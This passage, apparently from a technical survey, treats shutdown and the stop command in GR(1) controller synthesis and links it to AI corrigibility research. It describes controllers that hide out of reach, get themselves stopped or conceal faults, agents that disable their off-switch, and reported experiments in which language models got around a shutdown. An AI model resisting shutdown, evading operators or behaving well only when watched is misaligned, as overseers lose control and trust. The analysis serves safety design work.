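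A robot can also meet this condition while rarely being within reach. If the warehouse robot comes within reach for one step in every thousand, an inspector who arrived at exactly those steps could still check it infinitely often, so the robot counts as cooperative. In practice it would almost never be inspected or switched off. A designer who wants regular access has to write a guarantee with a deadline, such as a limit on how many steps in a row the robot may be out of reach.

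*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) presents a way to synthesize "kind" controllers, which never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption. It also presents heuristics that quickly detect specifications under which a controller could prevent this. The paper reports that both are effective on benchmarks from the literature. As with cooperative synthesis, a kind controller doesn't exist for every realizable specification. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) presents a third method, non-conflicting synthesis, which requires that the environment always remain able to meet its liveness assumptions.

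Other remedies change what the designer has to specify. Bloem and colleagues judge a range of methods against four aims, and none achieves all four. The aims are for the controller to be correct, do as well as possible when assumptions fail, keep trying when success isn't certain, and cooperate with the environment.

- **Checking the assumptions with the roles swapped.** The designer asks whether the environment can meet its assumptions whatever the controller does. If so, no controller can prevent it. Bloem and colleagues consider this condition rather strong, and the inspector example fails it.
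- **Robust synthesis.** The algorithm limits how badly the guarantees may fail relative to how badly the assumptions fail. Counting the steps at which a safety assumption fails is easy, but there is no such count for a liveness assumption like GF check.
- **Assume-guarantee synthesis.** The algorithm designs both sides, so that each works with any partner that keeps its own specification. The inspector would then need a specification too. There may also be no solution, even when some pair of controllers could do the job together.
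- **Rational synthesis.** The algorithm assumes that everyone pursues a known goal and computes a strategy for each participant. This protects the inspector only if the designer has described the inspector's goals correctly and the inspector has no reason to depart from the computed strategy.

For its delivery robot, *Realizability Is Not Enough* recommends a simpler change, which is to drop the assumption that attempts eventually succeed and add a release clause to the goal. The robot must then, infinitely often, either finish or have an action fail. This formulation, without the `pending` variable, was the only one tested that produced working controllers in all six comparisons. However, a robot whose actions keep failing forever can meet this goal without ever finishing.

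The same change would be a mistake in the inspector example. With the goal GF (deliver ∨ ¬check), a robot that hides from the inspector succeeds at every step, even if it never delivers.

### Is this the same as disabling an off-switch?

The hiding robot case has the same logical structure as an agent disabling its off-switch. In both cases, the agent has a duty of the form "if this happens, do that" and satisfies it by making sure that "this" never happens. The stop duty G (stop → halt) has this form, so a controller that could cut the button's wire could satisfy the duty by doing so.

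However, a GR(1) controller has no preferences, so it lacks the incentive to resist shutdown that Soares and colleagues worry about in agents. The stuck forklift also satisfied its specification without making any deliveries, whereas an agent that disables its switch to protect its task would presumably go on to do the task.

This behavior is also much easier to detect in a synthesized controller than in a learned agent. The well-separation test runs before deployment and covers every strategy the model allows, including those no designer has thought of. If the test fails, it produces a strategy that forces an assumption to be false and a short list of the assumptions responsible. No comparable test exists for a learned agent's goals.

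This advantage depends on the model. If the designer forgets the line G (away → X ¬check), the inspector can reach the robot anywhere in the model, and the specification passes the test. Hiding then doesn't help the controller win, but nothing in the specification keeps it within reach either. The test also examines only assumptions, so it would not detect the controller that cuts the wire, because the stop duty is a guarantee and that controller satisfies it.

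## Keeping the stop command usable

A robot can avoid halting without breaking its duty to stop by going where the command can't reach it. In our own example, an operator stops a robot mower with a radio transmitter in the farmhouse, and the signal reaches the near field but not the far one. The input `stop` is true when the mower receives the command, and the output `inrange` is true while the mower is within range.

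```
assumption:  G (¬inrange → X ¬stop)
guarantee:   G (stop → halt)
guarantee:   GF (mow ∨ stop)
```

One correct controller mows the near field, while another drives the mower to the far field and mows there forever. Pressing the button then has no effect, but the mower still satisfies the stop duty on every run because `stop` is never true. The well-separation test does not detect this problem because the mower hasn't made any assumption fail.

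The text search suggested earlier would reject this assumption because it mentions the stop command, even though it describes the radio. This false alarm is useful because a designer who specifies when the command cannot arrive also needs a guarantee that limits how often the mower gets into that situation.

### Availability as a safety guarantee

From the current state and the environment's rules alone, a tool can work out whether `stop` can be on in the next input. For the mower, this is possible exactly when `inrange` is true in the current state, so the designer can use an ordinary safety guarantee to require that the stop command be available at every step.

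```
G inrange
```

This confines the mower to the near field. If the task includes the far field, the specification becomes unrealizable, but the designer can instead limit how long the mower stays out of range. The memory variable `m` starts at zero and counts the consecutive steps the mower has spent out of range.

```
X m = m + 1 if ¬inrange, and 0 otherwise
G (m = k → inrange)
```

If the operator holds the button down, the command now arrives within about k steps. A quick tap while the mower is away is lost unless the transmitter keeps repeating the command.

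The switch can also break. Suppose the input `broken` is true while the receiver is out of order, and the mower can repair it with the output `fix`.

```
assumption:  G (broken → ¬stop)
assumption:  G ((broken ∧ fix) → X ¬broken)
guarantee:   GF ¬broken
```

The guarantee is realizable because the mower can attempt a repair whenever the receiver breaks. If the mower had no means of repair, the environment could leave the receiver broken forever, and no controller could satisfy the guarantee. The designer would then have to use the weaker guarantee G (broken → notify), which requires the mower to tell the programmers about the fault. Soares and colleagues allow this weaker option.

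GF ¬broken sets no deadline for repairs, so the mower could work for a year with a broken receiver. The rule G (broken → ¬mow) prevents this. It also makes the repair duty redundant, because the mower now has to repair the receiver to satisfy its task. The task requires it to mow or receive a stop command infinitely often, and it can do neither while the receiver is broken.

These guarantees cover only the modeled ways of losing the switch. For example, if the model omits the cable to the transmitter's aerial, a mower can cut that cable without violating the specification.

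### When the way back depends on other people

Suppose the far field lies behind a gate that farm workers open and shut. Once the mower is there, no controller can guarantee that it will return within k steps, or at all, because the gate may stay shut. The designer can still require that a return remain possible, so the mower must not park across the gateway, ignore the gate forever, or drive down a bank it can't climb.

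Computation tree logic (CTL) can express this. It adds two operators to those of LTL. A means "on every run from here", and E means "on some run from here".

```
AG EF inrange
```

The formula means that at every point of every run, some continuation brings the mower back into range. The controller is fixed, so the continuations differ only in their inputs, such as when the gate opens. Bloem, Schewe and Khalimov (2017) give the same formula in _CTL* Synthesis via LTL Synthesis_ for a system that can always be reset, and call this an important property that LTL cannot express.

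*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, by Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, uses a small graph to show why no condition on single runs can express the requirement that a particular state be reachable from everywhere. The whole graph meets this requirement, but one of its runs circles through three other states forever, and that run taken alone does not. A condition on single runs could not fail in this way, because if every run in a collection meets it, so does any run picked out of the collection.

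A controller can't pick out runs in this way, since it has to accept whatever inputs arrive, but the argument can be adapted. Suppose that some LTL formula accepted exactly the controllers that satisfy AG EF inrange. Take a controller that never leaves the far field, and any one of its runs, in which the gate opens and shuts in some particular pattern. A different controller could stay in the far field while the gate follows that pattern, and come home at the next opening after the gate departs from it. Such a departure is always possible, so the second controller satisfies AG EF inrange, and the formula has to accept all its runs. One of them is the run where the gate never departs from the pattern, which is also the run we took from the first controller. The same reasoning works for every pattern, so the formula accepts the controller that never comes back. (A finite controller can follow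 only patterns that eventually repeat, but an LTL formula that fails on any run of a finite controller also fails on one of these.)

### The maze robot that parks in the way

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck start with a maze of three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so robots can move between rows only through the middle column. One robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The specification assumes that a second robot keeps visiting the other two corners, and therefore eventually leaves the middle column.

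The GR(1) tool Slugs returned a controller that makes the first robot wait for the second to go up, then drive into the lower left corner and stay there forever. The second robot can then never reach that corner again, so the assumption fails and the first robot no longer has to visit anything. If the second robot is slow to set off, the first one parks in the middle passage instead.

Their remedy, non-conflicting synthesis, adds a condition on finite beginnings of runs, or prefixes.

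```
pfx(L(f)) = pfx(L(f) ∩ L(A))
```

Here L(f) is the set of runs that can occur under the controller f, L(A) is the set of runs where all the liveness assumptions hold, and pfx gives the prefixes of the runs in a set. Every prefix of a run under f must have a continuation under f in which the assumptions hold. In the maze, the two robots now take turns in the passage.

The algorithm adds a fourth loop, called Path here, to the three loops of ordinary GR(1) synthesis. For one goal and one assumption, it computes the following.

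```
ν Win. μ Near. ν Stay. μ Path.
    (Js ∩ Pre(Win))  ∪  Pre(Near)  ∪  (¬Je ∩ CondPre(Path, Stay ∩ ¬Je))
```

CondPre(P, P′) contains the states from which some move leads into P and the controller can make sure that the next state is in P or P′. In the ordinary algorithm, a controller may wait in a state as long as it can remain in Stay. The modified algorithm also requires a way out of the waiting. Path starts empty and grows outwards from the goal and from states already in Near, so it never includes a state where the controller has blocked every exit.

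We can see the effect in the warehouse robot from the previous section, which can deliver only during an inspector's check and can hide from the inspector. If we omit the states with a check but no delivery, the new loop is as follows.

```
Path = ∅, then {delivery}, then {delivery, near}, then {delivery, near, away}
```

The algorithm adds the state `near` because the inspector may come, and the robot can then deliver. It adds `away` only because the robot can go back to `near`. The controller heads for states that were added earlier, so the robot returns from `away` at once and stays within reach while it waits. Ordinary synthesis would have let the robot stay in `away`.

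This construction ensures the prefix condition if meeting the goals infinitely often requires the assumptions to hold. That is true in the warehouse, where every delivery needs a check. Otherwise, the designer adds the missing assumptions to the goals, which leaves the original implication unchanged.

### What the extra loop costs

The number of symbolic steps grows at the same rate as in ordinary GR(1) synthesis, but an algorithm that lists states one by one does worse than its ordinary counterpart. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck measured the following on mazes of different sizes.

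| Maze (columns × rows) | Goals per robot | Ordinary synthesis | Non-conflicting synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 2 | 10 states, under 1 second | 46 states, under 1 second |
| 3 × 10 | 10 | 34 states, under 1 second | 1,401 states, 8 seconds |
| 3 × 20 | 20 | 64 states, 21 seconds | 5,799 states, 201 seconds |
| 63 × 2 | 2 | 397 states, under 1 second | 14,259 states, 32 seconds |

Every controller in the "ordinary" column blocks the other robot. These controllers are so small because parking takes few states. For a fairer comparison, the researchers let the second robot move two cells at a time and jump over the first, so the first could not block it. In the 3 × 20 maze, the ordinary controller then had 3,926 states and took 37 seconds, while the non-conflicting one had 6,000 states and took 163 seconds.

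The prefix condition also assumes a very flexible environment. The second robot may need to recharge in the lower left corner before it goes up, while the first robot's controller leaves only the direct route open. The condition still holds because the model contains a suitable continuation, but the second robot can't follow it. An operator may have the same problem if the only way to regain contact is to open the gate at one particular moment.

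### Possibility as a requirement of its own

Non-conflicting synthesis protects assumptions, so to use it for the mower, the designer would have to write GF inrange as an assumption. The mower would then have no obligation to mow on any run where the gate stays shut forever. Obliging games, which Chatterjee, Horn and Löding introduced in 2010, avoid this by separating a strong objective from a weak one. The controller must achieve the strong objective on every run and ensure that every prefix has some continuation that also achieves the weak objective (Hausmann and Piterman, 2024, *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games*). A controller that does both is called "graciously winning".

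For the mower, the strong objective is the whole specification, including the stop duty and the task, and the weak objective is GF inrange. The mower must then keep mowing behind a shut gate and keep a return possible.

Hausmann and Piterman solve these games by making the controller commit to a witness, a complete future run that achieves both objectives. The opponent can follow the witness to check it, or leave it at any point where the opponent has a choice. If the opponent leaves, the controller must produce a new witness from that point. Finite descriptions can replace the infinite witnesses, and the memory that a controller needs grows only linearly with the size of the weak objective, whereas earlier bounds were generally exponential. Adding "and contact remains possible" to a large specification therefore requires fairly little extra memory.

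Designers who need more than one nested possibility can use CTL*, a logic that includes both LTL and CTL. Bloem, Schewe and Khalimov translate a CTL* specification into LTL by giving the controller extra outputs. For each "on some run" in the specification, these outputs list inputs that would produce a run with the required property, and the LTL formula requires that property to hold if those inputs arrive. The LTL formula can be exponentially longer, but the worst-case complexity stays doubly exponential in the size of the original specification, as for LTL. In their experiments, the translation outperformed a specialized CTL* tool when only a few formulas went beyond LTL. The extra outputs are normally hidden from users, but they would be worth displaying on the mower because they amount to instructions for getting the mower back.

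_GR(1)*_ (Amram, Maoz and Pistiner, 2021) stays closer to GR(1) and adds existential guarantees, which require that something be possible, not that it always happen. The motivation is that engineers often describe requirements as use cases, such as a customer cancelling an order, and ordinary GR(1) can't require that a use case be possible. The extension can express guarantees that LTL cannot, and its synthesis procedure has the same time complexity as that of GR(1). This makes it the natural candidate for a designer who already has a GR(1) specification with a stop duty.

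None of these methods makes the controller do anything useful when an assumption fails for reasons other than the controller's own actions. Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, use the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that must visit every room if every door keeps opening. Existing methods stop the robot from blocking a door, but if a door stays shut for another reason, the robot doesn't have to clean any room. Solving both problems directly takes doubly exponential time in the number of assumptions and guarantees. They instead prepare one strategy for each subset of assumptions, and every strategy leaves all the doors free to open. The controller chooses among these strategies at random while monitors estimate which doors keep opening. It eventually settles on the right strategy, and in their benchmarks it did so within a few hundred steps.

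Their proof requires that the robot's movements not affect which doors keep opening, as long as it doesn't block any. That is reasonable for doors, but the proof doesn't carry over to operators, because they decide whether to visit or stop a robot based on what they see it do.

### The older tradition of nonblocking supervisors

Supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded in the 1980s, has had a condition of this kind from the start. A supervisor watches a machine and disables some of its events to keep it within a specification. The designer marks certain states, and the supervised machine is nonblocking if it can reach a marked state from every reachable state. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017) contrasts this with liveness, which requires that the machine actually reach marked states again and again. If the designer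 marks the states where the stop command can arrive, nonblocking becomes AG EF inrange.

Processes that terminate have a single least restrictive supervisor, which disables only what it must. Reactive synthesis returns some correct controller, but as the mower example shows, that controller may rule out options unnecessarily.

*Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (Majumdar and Schmuck, 2020) translates supervisor synthesis for processes that run forever into an obliging game, which rules out supervisors that win by making the assumptions false. The most general earlier algorithm dates from 1995, and as far as Majumdar and Schmuck knew, nobody had implemented it.

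Nonblocking also has a weakness, because it accepts any route to a marked state. In *Supervisory Control with Progressive Events*, Ware and Malik show that synthesis with this condition sometimes gives undesired results, and they add "progressive events" so that designers can specify more precisely how a supervisor should complete its tasks. The mower needs something similar. If the model lets a flood wash the mower back into the near field, a return is always possible, so a mower that never drives home can still satisfy nonblocking.

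### Who has to cooperate

The flood shows an ambiguity in AG EF. "Some continuation" can depend on help from everyone who sets an input, including the operator, the farm workers and the weather. The operator would like the stronger assurance that contact is possible even if the others don't help.

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, designed a logic, ATL, for such statements. It replaces A and E with an operator that names the players who must be able to bring something about, whatever the rest do. Their example is a processor that needs access to a memory cell. The CTL formula requires only what they call collaborative possibility, that the processors can cooperate to give it access. The ATL formula requires adversarial possibility, that the processor can get access on its own. For the mower, the two versions are as follows.

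```
AG EF inrange
AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ F inrange
```

The lower line means that the operator always has a strategy for restoring contact. If this strategy must work against everything the mower could do, not just against one finished controller, the requirement fits into GR(1) after all. Whether such a strategy exists then depends only on the state of the game, so the designer can compute the set of states where one exists and add a safety guarantee that the mower never leaves that set. For example, an operator with a portable transmitter might be able to reach the mower anywhere in the far field but not on an island in the river. The guarantee would then let the mower enter the far field but not the island.

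The stronger requirement is therefore easier to synthesize. It rules out places from which a well-behaved mower would have come back by itself, but it also protects the operator if somebody later replaces the controller.

Computing the set requires checking an ATL formula, which takes time linear in the size of the game and in the length of the formula. This assumes that every player can see the whole state. Alur and colleagues show that the problem is undecidable in general if players have only partial information. Even if a winning strategy exists, an operator who doesn't know where the mower has gone may be unable to carry it out.

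### Successors of a controller that cannot change

The fourth desideratum of Soares and colleagues requires an agent to keep the stop command usable even when it modifies itself or creates new subsystems. There seems to be no published version of this requirement for synthesized controllers, so this interpretation is our own. A synthesized controller cannot alter its own states or rules, so it trivially satisfies the self-modification part, provided that none of its outputs can overwrite its program.

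Programmers may still want to replace the controller, and they need an input such as `update` to do so. The formulas that keep `stop` usable also apply to this input. But the old controller's proof doesn't cover its replacement, whose designers might leave out the stop duty. Every future specification must therefore include that duty, and people or a separate checking program must enforce this requirement.

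Suppose the controller can start other programs, or subsystems, with the output `launch` and send them a stop command with the output `relay`. The input `certified` is true if a checker has confirmed that the program waiting to be launched satisfies the same guarantees.

```
G (launch → certified)
G (stop → (halt ∧ relay ∧ ¬launch))
```

Since each program satisfies the same guarantees, it also stops its own subsystems. If each relay takes one step, a chain of ten programs takes about ten steps to stop, and a chain that grows without limit may never finish stopping. The designer can prevent this by numbering the programs, letting each launch only programs with a smaller number, and forbidding a program numbered zero from launching any. The input `certified` is harder to handle, because the checker can confirm the guarantees for another synthesized controller but not for a program such as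 a language model, which has no specification to check. A controller that obeys the upper line could therefore never launch a language model.

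## Not causing or preventing the stop command

A robot whose stop command works can still influence whether anyone gives it. It can hide a fault so the operator sees no reason to press the stop button, or drive somewhere alarming so the operator presses it immediately. Thornley proves a theorem about when agents cause or prevent the stop command in such ways.

The theorem is about an agent that can leave the stop button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The agent estimates that somebody will press the button with probability g if it leaves the button alone, a lower probability f if it chooses "prevent", and a higher probability h if it chooses "cause". The attempts have no other effects. Under six premises about its preferences, the agent reliably chooses "prevent" if it prefers the outcome without a press, and "cause" if it prefers the outcome with one. The only agents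 this does not apply to are those with no preference between the outcomes.

Two further theorems suggest that useful agents often have such a preference. Suppose an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short or a long life, and prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent can rank any two options and its rankings are consistent, it can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs. In the other theorem, an agent patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first will also give up the 50 facts to avoid a shutdown at the second step.

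### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proof, but argues that it leaves out what happens when a person asks the agent to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something it finds on a walk, but prefer to drop it once its owner tells it to. A shutdown request can change an agent's behaviour in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on would turn out badly, so the agent may come to prefer shutdown. And an agent that cares about respecting human preferences isn't indifferent between complying with a request and defying it, which violates one of Thornley's premises.

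Thornley doubts that training can reliably produce an aversion to interfering with the button, because the aversion might be too narrow or too weak. Thorstad replies that an agent needs this aversion only if it is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and resist requests to stop, which Thornley hasn't shown. Thorstad's objection is strongest once somebody has made a request. Before then, the agent has no request to learn from and may already be able to influence whether one comes.

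Thorstad also considers the experimental evidence thin. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling them to comply reduced this to 2 per cent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. None of the tasks involved significant harm, and all of these models are now well behind the best.

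### Why an uncertain robot might wait

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that has a positive reason to leave its switch alone. A robot doesn't know how much its plan is worth to a human. It can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. Suppose, to use our own numbers, that the plan is worth 4 with probability 3/4 and −8 with probability 1/4, and that being off is worth 0.

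| The robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for a human who always decides correctly | 3 |
| Wait for a human who tosses a coin | 0.5 |

Waiting for the human's decision is best as long as that decision is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time. Too much human error removes the reason to wait, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler. A robot that is certain of the plan's value has nothing to learn from the human, so any chance of human error makes waiting worse than its best alternative. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that when the human is boundedly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

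The bottom row of the table covers a robot that treats the human as an ordinary part of the environment, whose decision carries no information about the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that waiting is then never better than both alternatives. A GR(1) specification treats the operator the same way, so if a synthesized controller leaves the stop command alone, it must be for some reason other than the information in the operator's decision.

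### Which premises a synthesized controller meets

A synthesized controller has no beliefs about the operator and no expected utility. To compare it with Thornley's agent, we can treat the controller as if it preferred every run that satisfies the specification to every run that doesn't, had no other preferences, and judged each action by its worst possible outcome.

| Thornley's premise | Meaning | Does the controller meet it? |
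|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Other available options don't affect a preference between two lotteries | Yes |
| Transitivity | Preferences form a consistent order | Yes |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good outcomes makes no difference | Yes |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Interfering with the button doesn't matter in itself | Yes, unless a guarantee forbids it |
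| Backward Induction | The agent predicts its next choices and weighs them by probability | Only in part, because it looks ahead without probabilities |
| Better Chances | A higher probability of a preferred outcome is always better | No, unless the preferred outcome becomes certain |

Thornley regards Better Chances as close to a minimum for sensible action under uncertainty. The controller does not need it because its strategy has to win whether or not a press occurs, so reducing the probability of a press from 50 to 10 per cent makes no difference.

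If the stop command is a free input and the task has a release clause, the controller wins whether or not anybody presses stop. It then has no preference between the two outcomes, so the theorem doesn't apply. The drawback is that the specification rates one delivery a year as highly as a hundred a day. A designer can add soft requirements that reward faster work, but these rank runs more finely, and the controller may then prefer one outcome to the other.

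The exception in the bottom row matters once the designer models the operator's behaviour. Assuming that the operator will press stop in a certain situation makes h one, and assuming that the operator won't press it makes f zero.

### The robot that gets itself stopped

In our own example, a warehouse robot makes deliveries, and its operator presses stop whenever the robot enters a zone where people work. The designer writes this down as an assumption.

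```
assumption:  G (zone → X stop)
guarantee:   G (stop → halt)
guarantee:   G (X halt → (X zone) = zone)
guarantee:   GF (deliver ∨ stop)
```

Under the third line, a halted robot stays where it is. It also can't deliver. Suppose the robot enters the zone. The operator presses stop at the next step, and the robot halts. Because it is still in the zone, the operator presses stop again at the step after that. The robot never moves again, and each of those steps counts as a success under the release clause.

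A controller that stays out of the zone and makes deliveries is also correct, but a GR(1) tool may well return the one that enters the zone. If the robot starts one step from the zone and ten steps from the delivery point, the standard construction sends it into the zone because that is the quickest way to meet the goal.

Replacing the release clause with the assumption that the operator always eventually releases the button doesn't help. The robot can still enter the zone and stay there. The operator, by habit, then holds the button down forever, so the assumption fails and the robot no longer has to deliver anything.

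| | With the release clause | With the assumption GF ¬stop |
|---|---|---|
| Task | GF (deliver ∨ stop) | GF deliver |
| Why the robot wins in the zone | Being stopped meets the goal | The assumption fails |
| Well-separation test | Passes | Fails |
| Repaired formula | GF (deliver ∨ (stop ∧ ¬zone)) | Assumption: GF (¬stop ∨ zone) |

The release clause is still better for permanent shutdowns, but with it the well-separation test misses the problem here, because the robot gets itself stopped without making any assumption false. A text search for assumptions that mention stop would catch both versions. Deleting the line about the operator's habit also repairs both, because the controller can then no longer count on a press. The repaired formulas in the table are for a designer who needs to keep that line. Under them, the robot is excused for stops outside the zone, but not for those it causes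 by entering.

### Agents built to seek shutdown

The zone robot seeks shutdown by accident, but Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose deliberately building agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. Barriers prevent such an agent from reaching this goal until it has done useful work or developed a dangerous ability. In one example, the shutdown button is in a safe that the agent can open on its own only by breaking cryptographic codes. People give it access to the safe in return for completed tasks. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, so the goal works as a tripwire.

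Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to define and reward than human flourishing, and that an agent that has shut down can't keep gathering resources to make sure it has succeeded. The main objection, from Soares and colleagues, is the worry that the agent will manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this shows only that the barriers need improvement. For example, people could respond to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, which leaves the agent running with too little computing power to do anything. Misbehaving would then be a worse way for the agent to reach its goal than working.

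The warehouse has no such barrier, because driving into the zone is easier than making a delivery. Synthesis could test barriers before the agent runs. The designer would use the tool to search for a controller that gets itself stopped without doing the task. If one exists, its behavior shows where the barrier has a gap. If none exists, the barrier holds in the model, though an agent might still find a route that the model omits.

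The proposal has a serious drawback for an operator's emergency stop. The agent works only as long as people withhold the shutdown it seeks, so every stop rewards it, even one given for another reason. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that such an agent may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, which makes it a poor fit for the wider duty to accept correction.

### Non-influence as a comparison of runs

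If a robot enters the zone and the operator presses stop, we can't tell from that run alone whether the robot caused the press, because the operator might have pressed stop anyway. We have to compare that run with one in which the robot behaved differently, so non-influence is a hyperproperty.

HyperLTL, an extension of LTL, can express such comparisons because its formulas refer to several runs at once. The "facts" here are the inputs that may legitimately lead to a stop and that the robot can't change, including the operator's wishes. The model has to calculate the stop command from the facts and from what the operator sees the robot do. If the command were a free input, two runs could differ in their stop commands for no reason.

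```
∀π ∀π′. (facts_π ≠ facts_π′) R (stop_π = stop_π′)
```

The formula requires the stop commands in any two runs π and π′ to be the same for as long as the facts are the same. R requires its right side to hold up to and including the step where the left side first holds, or forever if that never happens. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2019) call this pattern independence in *Synthesizing Reactive Systems from Hyperproperties*, and give a test for whether such a formula has an equivalent in LTL. The test is to replace all the runs with a single one and see whether the meaning changes. Here the right side becomes stop_π = stop_π, which is always true, so the meaning changes and no LTL formula can express the requirement.

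The formula detects a robot that enters the zone only when its battery is low, because two runs with the same facts then have different stop commands. But it misses a robot that drives into the zone on every run, because that robot is stopped the same way each time. To detect the second robot, the designer must compare it with a reference robot, such as one that always takes an approved route. Thornley's "leave" option serves the same purpose, since it fixes the probability g against which interference is measured.

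The designer can return to GR(1) if the reference robot is fully specified and the model of the operator is deterministic. Memory variables simulate the reference robot alongside the real one, using the same facts, and refstop records whether the operator would have stopped the reference robot.

```
G (stop ↔ refstop)
```

Under this safety guarantee, the warehouse robot stays out of the zone if the reference robot does. The result depends on the choice of reference. If the reference robot never moves, a working robot counts as causing a stop whenever an operator stops it because somebody is in its way.

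### What HyperLTL synthesis can solve

Without a reference robot, the designer has to synthesize the controller from a HyperLTL specification, and for some kinds of comparison between runs, no algorithm can always decide whether such a controller exists. Finkbeiner and colleagues classify HyperLTL formulas by how they refer to runs.

| Form of the requirement | Is realizability decidable? |
|---|---|
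| Certain runs exist | Yes |
| Certain runs exist, and every run relates to them in a given way | Yes |
| Any two or more runs relate in a given way | Not in general |
| The same, but the formula is "linear" | Yes |
| For every run, a suitable other run exists | Not in general |

Two independence requirements are enough to make synthesis undecidable. If one output may depend only on input a and another only on input b, the controller amounts to two machines without access to each other's inputs, and no algorithm can solve all such problems. A formula is linear if the sets of permitted inputs can be ordered so that each contains the one before. Non-influence with a single set of facts meets this condition, because the stop command may depend on the facts while the robot's other outputs may depend on everything. The requirements for a robot with two supervisors, each of whom may react only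 to a different kind of fact, can fail to meet it.

For formulas that must hold for every pair or larger group of runs, Finkbeiner and colleagues also built a tool, BoSyHyper, that searches for a controller with at most a given number of states and can also search for counterexamples of limited size. In one example, a system records decisions and must keep them secret until it receives a command to publish. Given only the LTL part of the specification, an ordinary tool produced a system that revealed each decision immediately. With the secrecy requirement added in HyperLTL, BoSyHyper produced one that waits for the command. *Realizing Omega-regular Hyperproperties* (2021) extends the approach to a more expressive logic and shows that the logic's decidable fragments can't be made larger in general.

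### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define the agent's relation to the stop command by what would happen if somebody intervened to change the command. A shutdown-instructable agent meets three conditions.

- **Obedience.** It shuts down with certainty if somebody intervenes to give the command, including in situations where the command would never have come by itself.
- **Vigilance.** It ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information the human has, shutting down has higher expected utility than continuing.
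- **Caution.** Shutting it down has an expected utility of at least zero, the neutral level. Otherwise it could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Requiring the controller to halt whenever a free input signals stop gives obedience in the model, because the command can arrive after any possible history. If an assumption rules the command out in some situation, the requirement gives only a weaker form of obedience, which covers the commands that actually arise. The other two conditions, vigilance and caution, depend on the human's utility function, which GR(1) can't represent. A designer can at best approximate them, for instance by requiring truthful warnings for vigilance and a safe landing after every stop for caution.

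Carey and Everitt also analyse causal indifference, a method that makes an agent prepare for both a stop and no stop while ignoring any influence it has over which one comes. Synthesis with stop as a free input does much the same, because the controller must meet its specification in either case. They point out that causal indifference gives an agent no incentive to inform the human properly, and neither does synthesis. The controller may also influence the operator even when doing so doesn't help it meet its specification. For example, a robot that takes a short cut through the zone will be stopped even if its designer never modelled the operator's habit.

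### Controllers that learn from being stopped

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers agents that learn from rewards while people occasionally interrupt them. If interruptions reduce its reward, such an agent may learn to avoid them, for instance by disabling its stop button. A safely interruptible agent learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a standard learning method, already has this property, and that a related method, Sarsa, needs only a small change. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming the agent makes the best choice afterwards, whereas Sarsa uses the action actually taken next, which may be a forced stop.

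A fixed controller meets this condition because it learns nothing. The condition matters again if the system revises its specification from experience, as some repair methods for failed assumptions do. Suppose a program looks for regularities in the warehouse robot's records and adds them as assumptions. After enough stops in the zone, it could add G (zone → X stop), and the next controller might drive there to trigger a stop. If nobody has pressed stop for a year, the program could add G ¬stop, and the stop duty would have no effect in the model. The earlier rule that no assumption may mention the stop command would prevent both additions.

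### Truthful reports and what they leave out

Truthful reporting is the easiest part of the ban on manipulation to express in GR(1). Suppose the input `fault` is true while the robot detects a fault, and the output `light` controls a warning light.

```
G (light ↔ fault)
```

This safety guarantee forbids both hiding a fault and raising a false alarm. The robot with faulty brakes may therefore switch on the light to give its operator an honest reason to stop it, but not for any other purpose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly requires that an agent never try to cause a shutdown the human doesn't want or block one the human wants.

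Without this guarantee, completing the task can require concealment. In another of our own examples, the operator presses stop only after seeing the warning light, and the robot must then stay stopped until somebody resets it.

```
assumption:  G (¬light → X ¬stop)
guarantee:   G ((stop ∨ latched) → halt)
guarantee:   GF deliver
```

If nobody presses stop at the first step, a controller can satisfy this specification only by keeping the light off forever, because a single stop might never end. Adding the truthfulness guarantee makes the specification unrealizable, which exposes the conflict. Changing the task to GF (deliver ∨ latched) lets the robot report its faults and still meet its specification.

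The guarantee ties the light only to faults the robot detects. If the robot detects faults only by running a self-test, a controller can avoid detecting them by never running one, so the designer also needs to set a deadline for tests. The operator also learns from how the robot behaves, and a robot that drives carefully only while someone is watching misleads the operator even if its light is accurate. A designer can prevent this by withholding any input that reveals whether someone is watching, so that the controller's behavior can't depend on it.

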